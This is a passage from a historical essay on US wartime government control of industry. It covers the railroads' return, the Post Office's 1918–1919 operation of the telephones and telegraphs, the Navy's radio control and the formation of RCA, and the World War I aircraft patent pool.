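The government had promised to return the railroads in substantially the condition in which it took them, but nobody had surveyed the track or counted the supplies at the start. The companies wanted to compare the physical work done before and during federal control. They argued that inexperienced crews had accomplished less in a day, so equal spending had bought less maintenance. The government wanted to compare spending, adjusted for wages and prices. In August 1921 the Commission adopted the government's approach for the guarantee period, reasoning that the parties would have written labor efficiency into the contract if they had meant to cover it.

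Hines maintained that the government had on the whole met its obligation. According to Dixon, impartial experts generally agreed that ties, rails and ballast had deteriorated and that freight cars were in poor shape, though locomotives were in good repair. The companies eventually claimed $768 million for neglected maintenance, apparently far more than they expected to get. By July 1921 Davis had settled claims of $226 million for $68 million, about 30 cents on the dollar.

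Slow payment hurt the companies as well. The Treasury decided that it could make only one final payment to each railroad after the guarantee expired, which tied up about $600 million when many railroads badly needed cash. Congress authorized partial payments in February 1921. Disputes over the accounts went on for years. In March 1926 the Supreme Court was still ruling on what the final settlements covered, in a case about army transport bills from before the takeover.

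### The shop strike and what lasted

The Labor Board had nine members, three each for the companies, the workers and the public. It could hear disputes and issue decisions but could not enforce them. In 1921, as traffic fell, it cut wages by 12 percent. A second cut in 1922 returned the pay of shop workers, who repaired cars and locomotives, to roughly its level at the end of federal control.

About 400,000 workers walked out on July 1, 1922. They were also protesting railroads that sent repairs to outside shops to escape the Board's rulings. The attorney general obtained an injunction in September, and the strike gradually collapsed. Some companies took the strikers back with their seniority, but most kept the replacements they had hired, and many set up company unions.

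By then both sides had defied the Board. In 1926 Congress replaced it with a system that the unions and most railroad executives had worked out together. Arbitration became voluntary, but its results were binding. If a dispute threatened to interrupt traffic, the president could appoint a board to investigate, and neither side could change the disputed conditions until 30 days after that board reported. Cunningham found no interruptions to traffic from strikes between 1926 and 1928.

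Little of McAdoo's operating system survived, but the *Transportation Act of 1920* removed some of the obstacles that had defeated the Railroads' War Board. It allowed railroads to pool traffic and earnings with the Commission's approval, and it gave the Commission emergency powers over the use of cars. A future government could therefore do some of what had required a seizure in 1917 without seizing the railroads. The act also left intact the president's power under the 1916 law to seize them in wartime.

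## The Post Office's year in charge of telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919

The 1916 law that Wilson used to seize the railroads covered only transportation, so his administration sought another law from Congress before taking over the country's telephone and telegraph companies. The Post Office controlled the companies from August 1, 1918, to July 31, 1919, though their executives kept running nearly all of them. By the end, rates had risen, telephone operators had gone on strike, and few members of Congress still defended public ownership, which had been a respectable idea before the war.

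### The campaign for a postal telephone

Congress paid for America's first telegraph line, between Washington and Baltimore, in 1843, and the Post Office ran it for two years before leasing it to a private company in 1847, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*. Many later postmasters general wanted the telegraph back. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) counts more than 70 bills for a postal telegraph by 1914 and 16 favorable committee reports, but no bill became law. Britain's Post Office bought the telegraphs in 1870 and the last large private telephone company in 1912, which left the United States as the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system.

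Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general from 1913, wanted the Post Office to run both the telegraphs and the telephones. In January 1914 he sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages making the case. His ally David Lewis, a congressman from Maryland, called the plan "postalization". They argued that telephone service was a natural monopoly, and that the Post Office should run it because everyone depended on it.

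Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, also favored a monopoly, but he wanted a private one under public regulation. AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, which ran the main long-distance lines and many of the local exchanges. Vail warned that "government ownership would be an unregulated monopoly", according to American Heritage's *The Business of America* (2025). In December 1913, AT&T settled an antitrust dispute with the Wilson administration by promising to stop buying competing telephone companies, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. The settlement, known as the Kingsbury Commitment after the AT&T vice president who negotiated it, removed much of Wilson's interest in public ownership.

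Burleson repeated his proposal every year without success. In January 1918 Representative James Aswell of Louisiana introduced a bill for permanent government operation of the telephones, but it died in committee. Aswell tried again in June with a resolution that applied only during the war.

### Spies, secrecy and a strike

Burleson told the House committee that government control was necessary to keep spies from using the wires. He also warned that much of the system might stop working. The Commercial Telegraphers' Union had called a strike for July 8 to make Western Union accept the union, and withdrew the call only when the secretary of labor asked.

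The committee heard three witnesses on July 2, all cabinet members who favored the takeover. Their testimony appears in *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), a collection of documents the FCC assembled while investigating AT&T. Secretary of War Newton Baker admitted that the takeover was not a military necessity "at this minute", but said it could become one the next. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels called it a war measure, but when a congressman asked how long it should continue, he answered that "it ought to last forever". Burleson said nobody should use the war to impose a pet policy, but predicted that if the Post Office ran the wires as well as it ran the mail, the companies would probably never get them back.

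His main example of the need for secrecy was weak. General Pershing, the American commander in France, would not tell postal workers where his units were going, so soldiers had taken over delivery of the troops' mail. A congressman on the committee replied that the army evidently did not trust the Post Office's staff. Giving the same department control of the telephones would have done little to solve that.

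In the House debate, Martin Madden, an Illinois Republican, complained that Wilson had not explicitly asked for the power to take control, but conceded that no member would refuse him if he asked. Supporters then produced a letter from Wilson, and the resolution passed by 222 votes to 4. It allowed federal control only until the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. A company that disliked the president's offer of compensation could take 75 percent of it and sue for more.

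Wilson had given assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraphers went on strike. He signed the resolution on July 16 and used it six days later, although no strike was under way. The threat of spies does not easily explain the timing, because he had taken control of radio on the day the country entered the war but left the telephones alone for another 15 months. On November 2 he added the undersea cables. Burleson's order taking possession of them is dated November 18, a week after the armistice, which strengthened the suspicion that he wanted permanent control.

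### Who ran the wires

According to Galbi's *Government Takeover of All Telephone Systems* (2010), the government had taken over about 53,000 telephone companies, most of them tiny, and had no organization capable of running them. Burleson set up a Wire Control Board of himself, two Post Office officials and Lewis, who was by then on the Tariff Commission. On August 1 Burleson ordered all employees to stay in their jobs and keep reporting to the same superiors. In November he exempted cooperative telephone systems from all his orders.

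On his way to Washington at the end of July, Vail told two colleagues that he had never felt so helpless, since the government could do what it liked with AT&T. But he promised Burleson the company's full help and let him decide the compensation. Burleson later told Vail's biographer that he had expected an autocrat and found "a great, unselfish patriot", who became his confidential adviser on telephones.

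In December Burleson handed daily operation to a board of four industry executives, two from AT&T, one from Western Union and one from the independent telephone companies. Union Bethell, AT&T's first vice president, was the chairman. By March 1919 Bethell had put the board's legal, engineering and accounting work for the Bell companies under the men who ran the same work at AT&T.

The seizure of the Bell System was very nearly a token one. Unlike McAdoo's railroad managers, the members of Burleson's board did not have to leave their companies, and AT&T kept paying Bethell and his staff. AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations.

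### The AT&T contract

Burleson accepted AT&T's proposal for compensation on October 5, 1918. The payment was based on what the Bell companies owed their investors, which was interest on their debts plus dividends at the average rate of the previous three years, about $65.1 million a year in total. The railroads' payments, by contrast, were based on past earnings. AT&T shareholders would keep receiving the usual $8 a share each year even if the telephones lost money.

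The government also paid the system's taxes, rents and pensions, and protected the companies from legal claims arising from federal control. If it contributed money for new lines, the Bell companies owned the lines at once, and AT&T could repay the government over 20 years at 5 percent interest.

Two of the terms were worth more to AT&T than they might appear. The local Bell companies had long paid AT&T 4.5 percent of their revenue for the use of its telephones and patents, and for research and engineering advice. The government agreed to keep paying this fee. It also agreed to set aside 5.72 percent of the book value of the plant each year for depreciation, the gradual wearing out of equipment. Any depreciation money the companies did not spend on replacements went into new Bell property.

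State regulators and cities had been disputing both charges, because higher costs justified higher rates. In a rate case in Birmingham, Alabama, the local Bell company claimed depreciation of 5.75 percent, while the city put it at a little under 4 percent. Two days after Burleson accepted the contract, the company's lawyer in Atlanta wrote to AT&T's general counsel, N. T. Guernsey, calling it "a magnificent piece of work" and asking for a copy to show the Alabama regulators.

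By a rough calculation, the choice of depreciation rate made a difference of about $21 million a year, more than the government's whole loss on the Bell System. Burleson (1918), in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, put the system's physical value at about $1.2 billion. Depreciation on that sum comes to about $69 million a year at AT&T's rate of 5.72 percent and $48 million at Birmingham's 4 percent. Birmingham's rate may have been too low for the country as a whole, but Burleson had little chance of breaking even once he had accepted AT&T's.

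### Mergers, and a company that refused

Burleson thought competition between telephone companies was wasteful. In many towns two companies had separate lines and their customers could not call each other, so some people paid for two telephones. On August 15, 1918, he told companies to go ahead with any mergers they had already planned and to plan new ones where the public wanted them. He appointed two men to negotiate the agreements, including Kingsbury, who had negotiated AT&T's promise not to buy its competitors. Burleson approved 34 mergers of competing systems during the year.

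Janson and Yoo see this as an important and neglected reason why AT&T regained its monopoly. The independents still had 45 percent of the market in 1913, but by 1934 the Bell System had 80 percent. Bell's purchases of telephone lines jumped in 1917, when the Justice Department began to let AT&T buy a competitor if it sold a similar number of telephones elsewhere. The independents had proposed that arrangement because competition was becoming too expensive. Bell's purchases peaked in 1918 and fell after the government returned the wires. Burleson seems to have sped up a consolidation that had already started.

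Burleson also ordered the telegraph companies to operate as one system. Clarence Mackay controlled the Postal Telegraph company, Western Union's main competitor, and the Commercial Cable Company, which had its own cables to Europe. In December 1918 Mackay refused to combine his cables with Western Union's. Burleson then transferred management of the cables from Mackay's executives to the president of Western Union. When the company continued to resist, he removed its officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role in March 1919 and put A. F. Adams, who represented the independents on the operating board, in charge.

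Burleson reportedly called Mackay's company a "parasite" because it served the profitable big cities and left the rest of the country to others. Mackay and Vail were subject to the same resolution and proclamation, but only Vail wanted what Burleson wanted. As a result, the seizure of Vail's company was nearly token, while Mackay lost control of his company to his competitors.

### Higher rates and a strike

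On August 28, 1918, Burleson introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone. Customers paid $5 if their service cost $2 a month or less, and $15 if it cost more than $4. Burleson presented the charge as a way to save scarce labor and materials by discouraging new orders. But AT&T had wanted such a charge for years, and on its own would have needed approval from state commissions one by one. After the armistice, Burleson reduced the charge to $3.50 and kept it, now saying that it covered the cost of installation.

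In December, after persistent lobbying by Vail, he raised long-distance rates by about 20 percent, effective January 21, 1919. The new schedule cut the price by half after 8:30 p.m. and by three-quarters after midnight, to move calls to hours when the lines were idle. In March he approved higher local rates for the Bell companies. The increases were worth some $40 million a year to the Bell System, or about 12 percent of its revenue.

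These increases were smaller than the general rise in prices, which Galbi puts at 17 percent a year between mid-1917 and mid-1919. AT&T's costs had risen. Its payroll grew from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, partly because it had more employees, and the price of copper doubled between 1914 and 1917. But supporters of public ownership had promised that telephones would cost less once nobody profited from them. Aswell said he owed Congress an apology for his resolution if government control meant higher rates.

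The takeover did not bring labor peace. Burleson had told Congress in 1918 that employees of a government telephone system should not belong to any outside organization, by which he apparently meant unions. That September he set up a committee on wages, with one member representing organized telephone workers. In April 1919 the operators lost patience and went on strike, stopping telephone service across much of New England. Burleson declared that nobody could strike against the government. He advised Wilson that giving in would be a fatal mistake, and estimated that extending the Boston operators' demands nationwide would cost the Bell companies nearly $40 million a year and the independents nearly $12 million. Under government control, every raise meant higher rates or a larger deficit for the Treasury.

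In June the telegraphers also went on strike, while the government still controlled the wires. Preventing a telegraphers' strike had been one of the main reasons for the takeover.

State regulators, who normally approved local prices, obtained court orders in ten states blocking $16 million of the rate increases. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 on June 2, 1919, that Congress could take over the telephone system under its war powers. Because the federal government was running the service, it could also set the price of calls within a state over the state's objections.

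AT&T's lawyers did much of the legal work for the government's side. The company lent its general solicitor to the Post Office to help prepare its defense of the rates, and Guernsey directed the case from the background.

### Why Congress gave the wires back

In November 1918 Burleson drafted a message for Wilson to send to Congress, asking it to continue federal control and arrange to buy the companies. He argued that the purchase could pay for itself in about 25 years because the government could borrow at a lower interest rate than the companies. For example, if investors were receiving $64 a year on every $1,000 of telephone property, and the government borrowed the $1,000 at 4 percent, it would owe $40 a year in interest. If it charged customers the same as before and saved the other $24 each year at 4 percent, it would have enough to repay the $1,000 after about 25 years.

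A House committee considered a purchase plan in January 1919, but most of its members preferred to return the wires at the end of the year. By the hearings that May and June, almost nobody defended federal control. State regulators wanted their authority back. Joseph Hayes, who led an association of Western Union employees, said his members, unlike railroad workers, strongly favored private control. Railroad workers had gained from federal control, but wire workers had become worse off under Burleson.

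Telegraph companies at first refused to transmit a *New York World* article that sharply criticized Burleson, and the refusal gave people who feared government censorship an example.

Wilson signed the law returning the wires on July 11, and the companies got them back at midnight on July 31. The 1918 resolution would have allowed federal control to continue until a peace treaty took effect, which had not yet happened, and the Post Office had expected to keep the wires for at least three years. Congress ended federal control early because it had become unpopular and could no longer be justified by the war.

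Janson and Yoo argue more broadly that governments have trouble running industries in which technology is changing and companies constantly need new capital, and do better with settled services such as water. A telephone company in 1919 had to keep building. Each new telephone required an average investment of about $150, and AT&T installed 168,000 of them in the first three months of that year, for a total of about $25 million. A private company can raise such sums by selling shares to investors willing to take a risk, while a government has to tax, borrow or charge customers more. Several European governments had also held back the telephone to protect their telegraph income. Burleson's 25-year plan covered the cost of the existing network but not the money needed to expand it.

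This may well be true over decades, but one year of federal control is weak evidence for it. AT&T's own engineers remained responsible for the technology. Under the contract, money for expansion came first from an AT&T bond issue and the companies' depreciation reserves. AT&T's borrowing costs rose to nearly 7 percent, but Kingsbury blamed the war. At the hearings he said the government lost money because rates had not risen as soon as expenses did. The railroads had lost money in 1918 for the same reason.

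### Who gained

The government lost far less on telephones and telegraphs than on the railroads. At the end of federal control, it owed AT&T about $13 million under the contract. AT&T gave up $4 million of this to settle quickly, and the government set aside another $5.2 million for the other companies.

AT&T came out of federal control better off. It had received its dividends, and the law returning the wires kept Burleson's rates in force for up to four months, which gave the company time to defend them before the state commissions. The connection charge, which had been justified as a war measure, continued after the war. The FCC noted that Vail began his campaign for the return of the wires in May 1919 and stepped it up after the Supreme Court had upheld the higher rates. By then AT&T had less to gain from a government guarantee. The FCC's investigators blamed the poor result on the contract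 and the form of organization rather than on government inefficiency, since the same people had run the telephones before, during and after federal control. The investigators were unsympathetic to AT&T, but the company's own letters support their conclusion.

Telephone customers paid more, though rates would probably have risen under private management too, but later. Rural customers may have benefited somewhat, because Burleson set uniform long-distance rates based on average costs and state regulators later averaged local rates in a similar way.

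Burleson lost the argument over ownership but got much of the consolidation he wanted. In 1919 he asked Congress to let telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The independents wanted this too, and in 1921 the Willis-Graham Act removed the antitrust barrier to telephone mergers.

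## The Navy's control of radio, 1917–1920

Wilson needed a new law from Congress to take over the telephones, but a 1912 law already allowed the president to take over radio stations in wartime. Wilson did so on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war. The Navy took the commercial stations it wanted, closed the other private ones and kept control until March 1, 1920. By then the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a new company that naval officers had helped create, had replaced the country's largest radio company.

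### Why radio came first

In 1917, radio was used mostly to send Morse code between ships and the shore, and it was the only quick way to reach a ship far out at sea. The Navy already ran 55 stations, so it had trained operators and a chain of command for running more. The Post Office had neither for telephones when it took control of them in 1918.

Unlike telephone companies, radio stations could also interfere with each other's signals. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, an unsent letter drafted a week before the declaration of war, Daniels (1917) called radio a "natural Government monopoly". He argued that because every transmitter sends its energy in all directions, only a limited number of messages can get through in one area, and nobody can own a piece of the air.

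Foreigners also owned much of the industry. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963) reports that by 1912 the only important American company still carrying radio messages was American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. When a federal agency later asked American Marconi to swear that US citizens owned more than half its stock, it could not. A German company had a station at Sayville, Long Island, that communicated directly with Germany.

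The Navy had been policing these companies since the start of the European war in August 1914, when Wilson ordered it to censor international radio messages, as White recounts in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*. American Marconi challenged the order. After the company's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, handled a message from a British cruiser, the Navy shut the station for three and a half months, until the company agreed to follow the rules.

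The Radio Act of 1912 gave Wilson all the power he needed to take over radio stations. In war, public peril or disaster, it let the president close a station, remove its equipment or have the government use it, with just compensation to the owner. Wilson had less need to seize the wires, because he could control what people sent over them while the companies kept running the service. According to the maritime security group CIMSEC, he issued a censorship order in the spring of 1917 that gave the Navy authority over undersea cables and the Army authority over telegraph and telephone lines.

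### Running some stations and closing the rest

In *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), Wilson told the Navy to take over the stations it needed "to the exclusion of any other control or use", and allowed it to close the others. Bryant (1919) reports in *The United States Naval Communication Service* that the Navy took 59 commercial stations, though Hanna puts the number at about 50. The stations taken included all the large private ones built for traffic across the Atlantic and Pacific.

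Bryant, the acting head of naval communications, said that the Navy Department sent about 125,000 messages in the year before the war and about a million in the year to April 1919. The Navy assumed that German submarines could find ships by their radio signals, so merchant ships stopped transmitting except in emergencies. They listened at fixed hours for orders from the shore, which depended on keeping other transmitters quiet.

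The Navy also silenced amateur radio operators, who numbered in the tens of thousands. *War!* (1917), an article in the American Radio Relay League's magazine, QST, reprinted the order, which required amateurs to lower their antennas to the ground, disconnect all their equipment and return a form confirming they had done so. In Buffalo, New York, deputies and police had closed more than 300 amateur stations by mid-April, according to *Shut Down and Called Up*.

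The order covered receivers as well as transmitters, probably because anyone with a receiver could overhear naval messages. The public could still use the railroads under McAdoo and the telephones under Burleson, but private citizens could not listen to the radio until the government lifted the ban in 1919. Many amateurs spent the war as military operators. QST encouraged them to join the Navy, which offered $30 a month or more.

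The Navy left the factories that made radio equipment in private hands but controlled them closely. *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the Navy, which needed more than 10,000 sets, gave up competitive bidding and assigned each item to companies it had chosen. The companies had two days to name a price, and the Navy limited any that tried to profiteer to cost plus 10 percent. If only one company could make an item, the Navy told it to teach a second. A few companies objected but gave in when officials suggested that the government might take over their plants.

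### The patent deadlock

The best receivers used the three-element vacuum tube, which could amplify a faint signal, but no company could legally make one on its own. American Marconi controlled the patent on an earlier two-element tube, and the inventor Lee De Forest held the patent on the three-element version. Each accused the other of infringement, and in September 1916 a court upheld both complaints. Neither could then make the three-element tube without the other's consent, as Howeth (1963) explains in *The Navy and the Patent Situation*.

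A 1910 law allowed patent owners to sue the United States for reasonable compensation if it used their inventions without a license. The law did not mention the government's suppliers. In 1915 American Marconi tried to stop Emil Simon from supplying the Navy with 25 transmitting sets. The lower courts ruled for Simon, reasoning that the law gave the government a license its contractors could rely on. Other manufacturers then felt safe building whatever the Navy specified.

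The Supreme Court took away that assurance on March 4, 1918, eleven months after the country entered the war. In *Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America v. Simon*, it held that the 1910 law did not protect a contractor whose equipment itself infringed a patent. If Simon had supplied only incomplete parts, and the infringement began when the Navy adjusted and used them, he had done nothing illegal. The justices sent the case back to the lower court to decide which had happened. Simon might still win, but other suppliers could not count on the same result, and they threatened to stop production.

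On March 29 Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the navy, wrote to the De Forest company and accepted, on the government's behalf, some of the responsibility for patent claims. He was ready to send similar letters to other suppliers. Congress made the protection general on July 1, 1918. If a company used or made a patented invention for the United States without a license, the patent owner could sue only the government, for "reasonable and entire compensation". In *Richmond Screw Anchor Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court confirmed that the act had ended the owner's claim against the contractor.

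Suppose the Navy ordered 1,000 receivers that used a Marconi circuit from a small factory. Before July 1918, Marconi could ask a judge to stop the factory. After that date, the Navy would get its receivers and Marconi could claim payment from the government. Marconi would still own the patent and could enforce it against anyone making receivers for private customers. In effect, the government had requisitioned the right to use the invention without taking over the company that owned it. The rule remains in the U.S. Code as section 1498 of title 28.

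In May 1921 a government board recommended paying the owners $2.87 million, about 7 percent of the $40.4 million the government had spent on radio equipment between 1910 and 1920. American Marconi had listed 350 patents but reduced the list to four, and the board awarded it $1.25 million. Congress refused to approve the payments and left the claims to the Court of Claims, where the government eventually settled nearly all of them.

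The 1918 law did not help anyone who wanted to sell radios to the public. The federal government had arranged a patent pool for aircraft in 1917, but the radio companies still had no such pool when the war ended. In 1919 the naval officer who would later chair the claims board said that none of the Navy's suppliers owned enough basic patents to make a complete transmitter or receiver without infringing someone else's.

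### Buying the stations without Congress

Daniels wanted the Navy to own the stations permanently. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* (1917), he warned that authority to operate or close them when war broke out "is not sufficient". Representative Joshua Alexander of Missouri had already introduced a House bill to expand government control of radio. It would have allowed the Navy to buy coastal stations from willing owners and to compete for commercial traffic. Daniels asked Congress to go further and buy every commercial station within two years.

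American Marconi led the opposition at the hearings in January 1917. Its general manager, Edward Nally, had complained that the government could set its competitors' rates and undercut them. He also argued that dealing with interference required research into its causes, and that the government was simply limiting the number of stations. Arthur Kennelly, a Harvard professor who headed the Institute of Radio Engineers, said that government ownership had slowed progress in Europe. Most amateur groups also opposed the bill, but the American Radio Relay League supported it. The bill was still in committee when the United States broke off relations with Germany.

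The Navy then began to nationalize the industry by purchase. In May 1918 it paid $1.6 million for the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, a California firm that made a powerful type of transmitter. Federal's representatives had told the Navy that Marconi was trying to buy them, but nobody confirmed this. An older history that Howeth quotes calls the sale suspicious and says that officials under suspicion resigned.

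The government also wanted to buy the radio sets that Marconi leased to American merchant ships. Marconi refused to sell the sets unless the Navy bought its coastal stations too, and Daniels agreed. They completed the deal on November 30, 1918, 19 days after the armistice. By then the Navy owned all but 16 of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918). Marconi kept title to its four high-power stations, but the Navy still controlled them.

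The official reason for bringing the merchant fleet's radio under the Navy was to keep the fleet's orders from competing with military ones. Howeth writes that the real aim was to weaken American Marconi and help Daniels get his monopoly. Howeth was a retired navy captain who generally took the Navy's side, which makes this admission more convincing.

When Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's control of radio permanent in December 1918, Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of spending public money on stations after the committee had declined to approve a purchase bill. The Navy won over many amateurs with an amendment, but Marconi and its allies continued to oppose the bill. The Republicans, who were much less friendly to public ownership, had just won both houses of Congress. On January 16, 1919, the committee unanimously set the bill aside. Daniels tried again in July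 and failed.

Daniels was right that somebody had to control the use of the airwaves, but the government could do that without owning the stations. Congress eventually chose to license private ones.

### How the Navy steered radio toward RCA

After the bill failed, most naval officers shifted their support to creating a strong American company. They were worried about the Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric transmitter powerful enough for reliable service across the Atlantic. The Navy had used one at the Marconi station it had seized in New Brunswick, New Jersey. The Engineering Bureau's *Radio Telegraphy*, part of the Navy's history of its war work, calls that station the best the Navy operated. British Marconi now wanted exclusive use of the alternator, and offered $3,048,000 for 24 transmitters and then another $1 million toward development costs (Howeth 1963, *The Navy and the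 Radio Corporation of America*).

Britain already dominated the undersea cables, and naval officers feared that this sale would let it dominate radio too. On April 7 and 8, 1919, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's executives in New York. They appealed to the directors' patriotism, and the directors voted to end the talks with Marconi.

Bullard reportedly told Owen Young, one of the directors, privately that Wilson himself wanted an American radio company. The evidence for Wilson's role comes mostly from what Young and Wilson's doctor said years later, after Wilson and Bullard had died. The evidence for the Navy Department's part is firmer, because Roosevelt had written to General Electric on April 4 asking it to consult the department before reaching any agreement with Marconi.

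General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and now had no buyer, so it agreed to consider forming its own radio company. Naval officers helped draft a charter under which the Navy would urge Congress to give the company a monopoly of long-distance radio, and the company would license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. Daniels returned from Europe at the end of May and declined to sign until he had discussed the monopoly with colleagues in the Cabinet and Congress. General Electric went ahead without him. But Daniels did promise to keep Federal Telegraph, a potential competitor, from building commercial transmitters until he had decided. The Navy could do this because it owned Federal's patents by then.

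By the summer, American Marconi had sold its coastal stations and could not get the alternator, and the Navy controlled its high-power stations. The company's British parent also feared that Congress might ban foreign control of radio. On September 5, the parent sold General Electric 364,826 shares in American Marconi.

General Electric incorporated RCA on October 17, 1919, and RCA took over American Marconi's business a month later. American Marconi's shareholders received RCA stock. RCA's directors and officers had to be US citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of its stock. At the company's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at board meetings. Nally became president. Most employees noticed no change except the company name on their paychecks.

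According to Hanna, the Navy refused to return the industry to its former owners and handed it to RCA. In Howeth's more detailed account, RCA bought the business privately, though the Navy had left the British owners little choice. When federal control ended on March 1, 1920, the high-power stations went to RCA as Marconi's successor.

The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought. Congress let these stations carry commercial messages where private service was inadequate, at first for two years and then permanently from 1927. The railroads and telephone companies had gone back to their prewar owners, but radio had a new dominant company, and the Navy owned most of the coastal stations.

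RCA soon gained much of the power the charter would have given it. The Navy pressed General Electric and AT&T to share their vacuum-tube patents so that ships could buy tubes, and the two companies signed a licensing agreement in July 1920. After further deals, RCA and its partners had rights to more than 2,000 patents. Because Daniels had never signed the charter, RCA had no obligation under it to license those patents to others.

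RCA refused to sell tubes to competing radio services, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper protested to Young in December 1920 that a few people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly. The Navy could no longer buy modern equipment through ordinary competitive bidding. RCA began selling tubes for use on competitors' ship stations in 1922, under strict conditions. It did not license other manufacturers on fair terms until 1927, after a federal investigation.

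## Government direction of aircraft makers, 1917–1945

The aircraft makers settled their patent disputes in July 1917, after Congress had voted money for a forced purchase of the most important patents. The radio companies did not settle theirs until after the First World War. The government left the aircraft factories in private hands and tried to direct them through patents, contracts and money. Few American-built combat aircraft reached the front before the armistice, but under much the same approach in the Second World War, American factories produced more than 96,000 aircraft in 1944 alone.

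### The Wright and Curtiss patents

A pilot keeps an airplane level by changing the lift on one wing relative to the other. The Wright brothers did this by twisting the wings in opposite directions, a method they patented in 1906. Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps called ailerons, which every airplane had by 1915. The Wrights sued him in 1909, claiming that their patent covered flaps too, and won in 1914. Curtiss then slightly changed how his ailerons worked, which forced the Wright company to sue again (Bittlingmayer 1988, *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*).

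Orville Wright sold the Wright Company in 1915. In December 1916 its new owners, trading as Wright-Martin, asked every major American aircraft maker for a royalty of 5 percent of the price of each airplane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The minimum would have hurt small companies most. A company that sold five airplanes a year at $8,000 each would have owed a quarter of its sales. Curtiss was also demanding royalties for his own inventions.

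### The threat and the pool

The War and Navy departments bought most of the country's aircraft and expected the makers to pass these fees on to them. In January 1917 the departments turned to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a two-year-old research body. NACA had no authority over the aviation business, but one of its leaders, Charles Walcott, was well connected in Washington, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*.

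The committee first considered asking Congress to require patent owners to license their inventions. In February Walcott instead asked Wilson for $1 million to acquire the basic patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise". Condemnation meant the government could take a patent from an unwilling owner and pay compensation. Congress approved the money in March, as a rider to a naval spending bill.

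The committee never spent the money. Walcott met the manufacturers on March 22 and told them that legal action against the patents was a last resort, according to NASA's history of the NACA (2024). He proposed a patent pool like the car makers' existing one, in which members licensed their patents to each other. As an alternative, he suggested to the secretary of war that the government could buy out Wright-Martin and Curtiss for $1 million each.

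After the United States entered the war, the British and French asked for perhaps ten times as many aircraft as Walcott had been planning for. A royalty that had looked modest could now be worth a great deal, and the manufacturers' talks broke down. The committee capped the royalties and brought in W. Benton Crisp, Curtiss's lawyer, who had earlier defeated the main automobile patent for Henry Ford. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to the patent pool in June and promptly received large government contracts. On July 24 the industry set up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run the pool.

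Members paid $1,000 to join and $200 for each airplane they built, which the association divided as follows.

| Recipient | Share of the $200 | When payments ended |
|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | When it had received $2 million, or when the Wright patent expired in 1923 |
| Curtiss | $40, rising to $175 once Wright-Martin's payments ended | When it had received $2 million, or when the Curtiss patent expired in 1933 |
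| The association | $25 | No fixed limit |

At $135 per airplane, Wright-Martin would reach its cap after about 14,800 airplanes. The government was soon planning to order over 20,000, so the cap was a real concession.

Members could use all the other patents in the pool for free, including most future ones. An inventor could collect a royalty on a later patent only if it made something new possible, departed radically from earlier practice or had cost a great deal to develop or buy. A board of three arbitrators decided which patents qualified, and nobody could appeal its decisions in court. Between 1929 and 1935 patent owners brought 159 patents to arbitration, and the arbitrators awarded payment for 51 and refused it for 87. By 1933 Wright-Martin and Curtiss, or their successors, had received $2 million each, while all other patent holders together had received $360,000. According to NASA,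 even the pool's strongest defenders could not deny that it favored large established companies over small inventors.

The government also gained the right to give one member's design to another manufacturer, which would pay the designer 1 percent of the price, up to $50,000 for each model. The members later dropped this provision.

Critics immediately called the association an "aircraft trust". The attorney general approved it in October 1917, but complaints about the $200 royalty continued. In the spring of 1918 the secretary of the navy reminded the association that the government still had the $1 million for a forced purchase, and the members agreed to halve the royalty. The association survived repeated investigations until an antitrust settlement closed it in 1975.

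### Did the patents block production?

Katznelson and Howells argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015) that aircraft makers faced no patent barrier in a market dominated by government orders. They reject the usual account that lawsuits had nearly paralyzed American aviation by 1917 and that the government rescued it. In their view, officials invented the patent blockade to persuade Congress to authorize a forced purchase, then used the threat of that purchase to push royalties down.

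There is good evidence that the patent lawsuits did not stop aircraft production. *The Anti Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) reviews earlier work that made this argument and adds more evidence. A judge ordered Curtiss to stop production in 1910, but another court soon suspended the order, and Curtiss kept building airplanes even after losing the case in 1914. From 1909 to 1917, he sold the US military 232 aircraft, while the Wright company sold it 26.

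Until March 1918, lower courts also did not let patent owners stop companies from building for the government, as in the *Simon* radio case. The military accounted for about 94 percent of American aircraft sales in 1917, so Wright-Martin had little power to stop the production that mattered most to the war.

Low demand explains the industry's weakness better than the patents do. Between 1908 and 1913, the United States spent $435,000 on aviation and Germany spent $28 million, according to the historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015). That ranked the United States thirteenth, behind Chile and Greece. The US Army ordered 59 airplanes in the eight years before 1916. When military orders largely stopped after the war, production fell from about 14,000 aircraft in 1918 to 263 in 1922, even though the patent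 pool had removed the patent problem.

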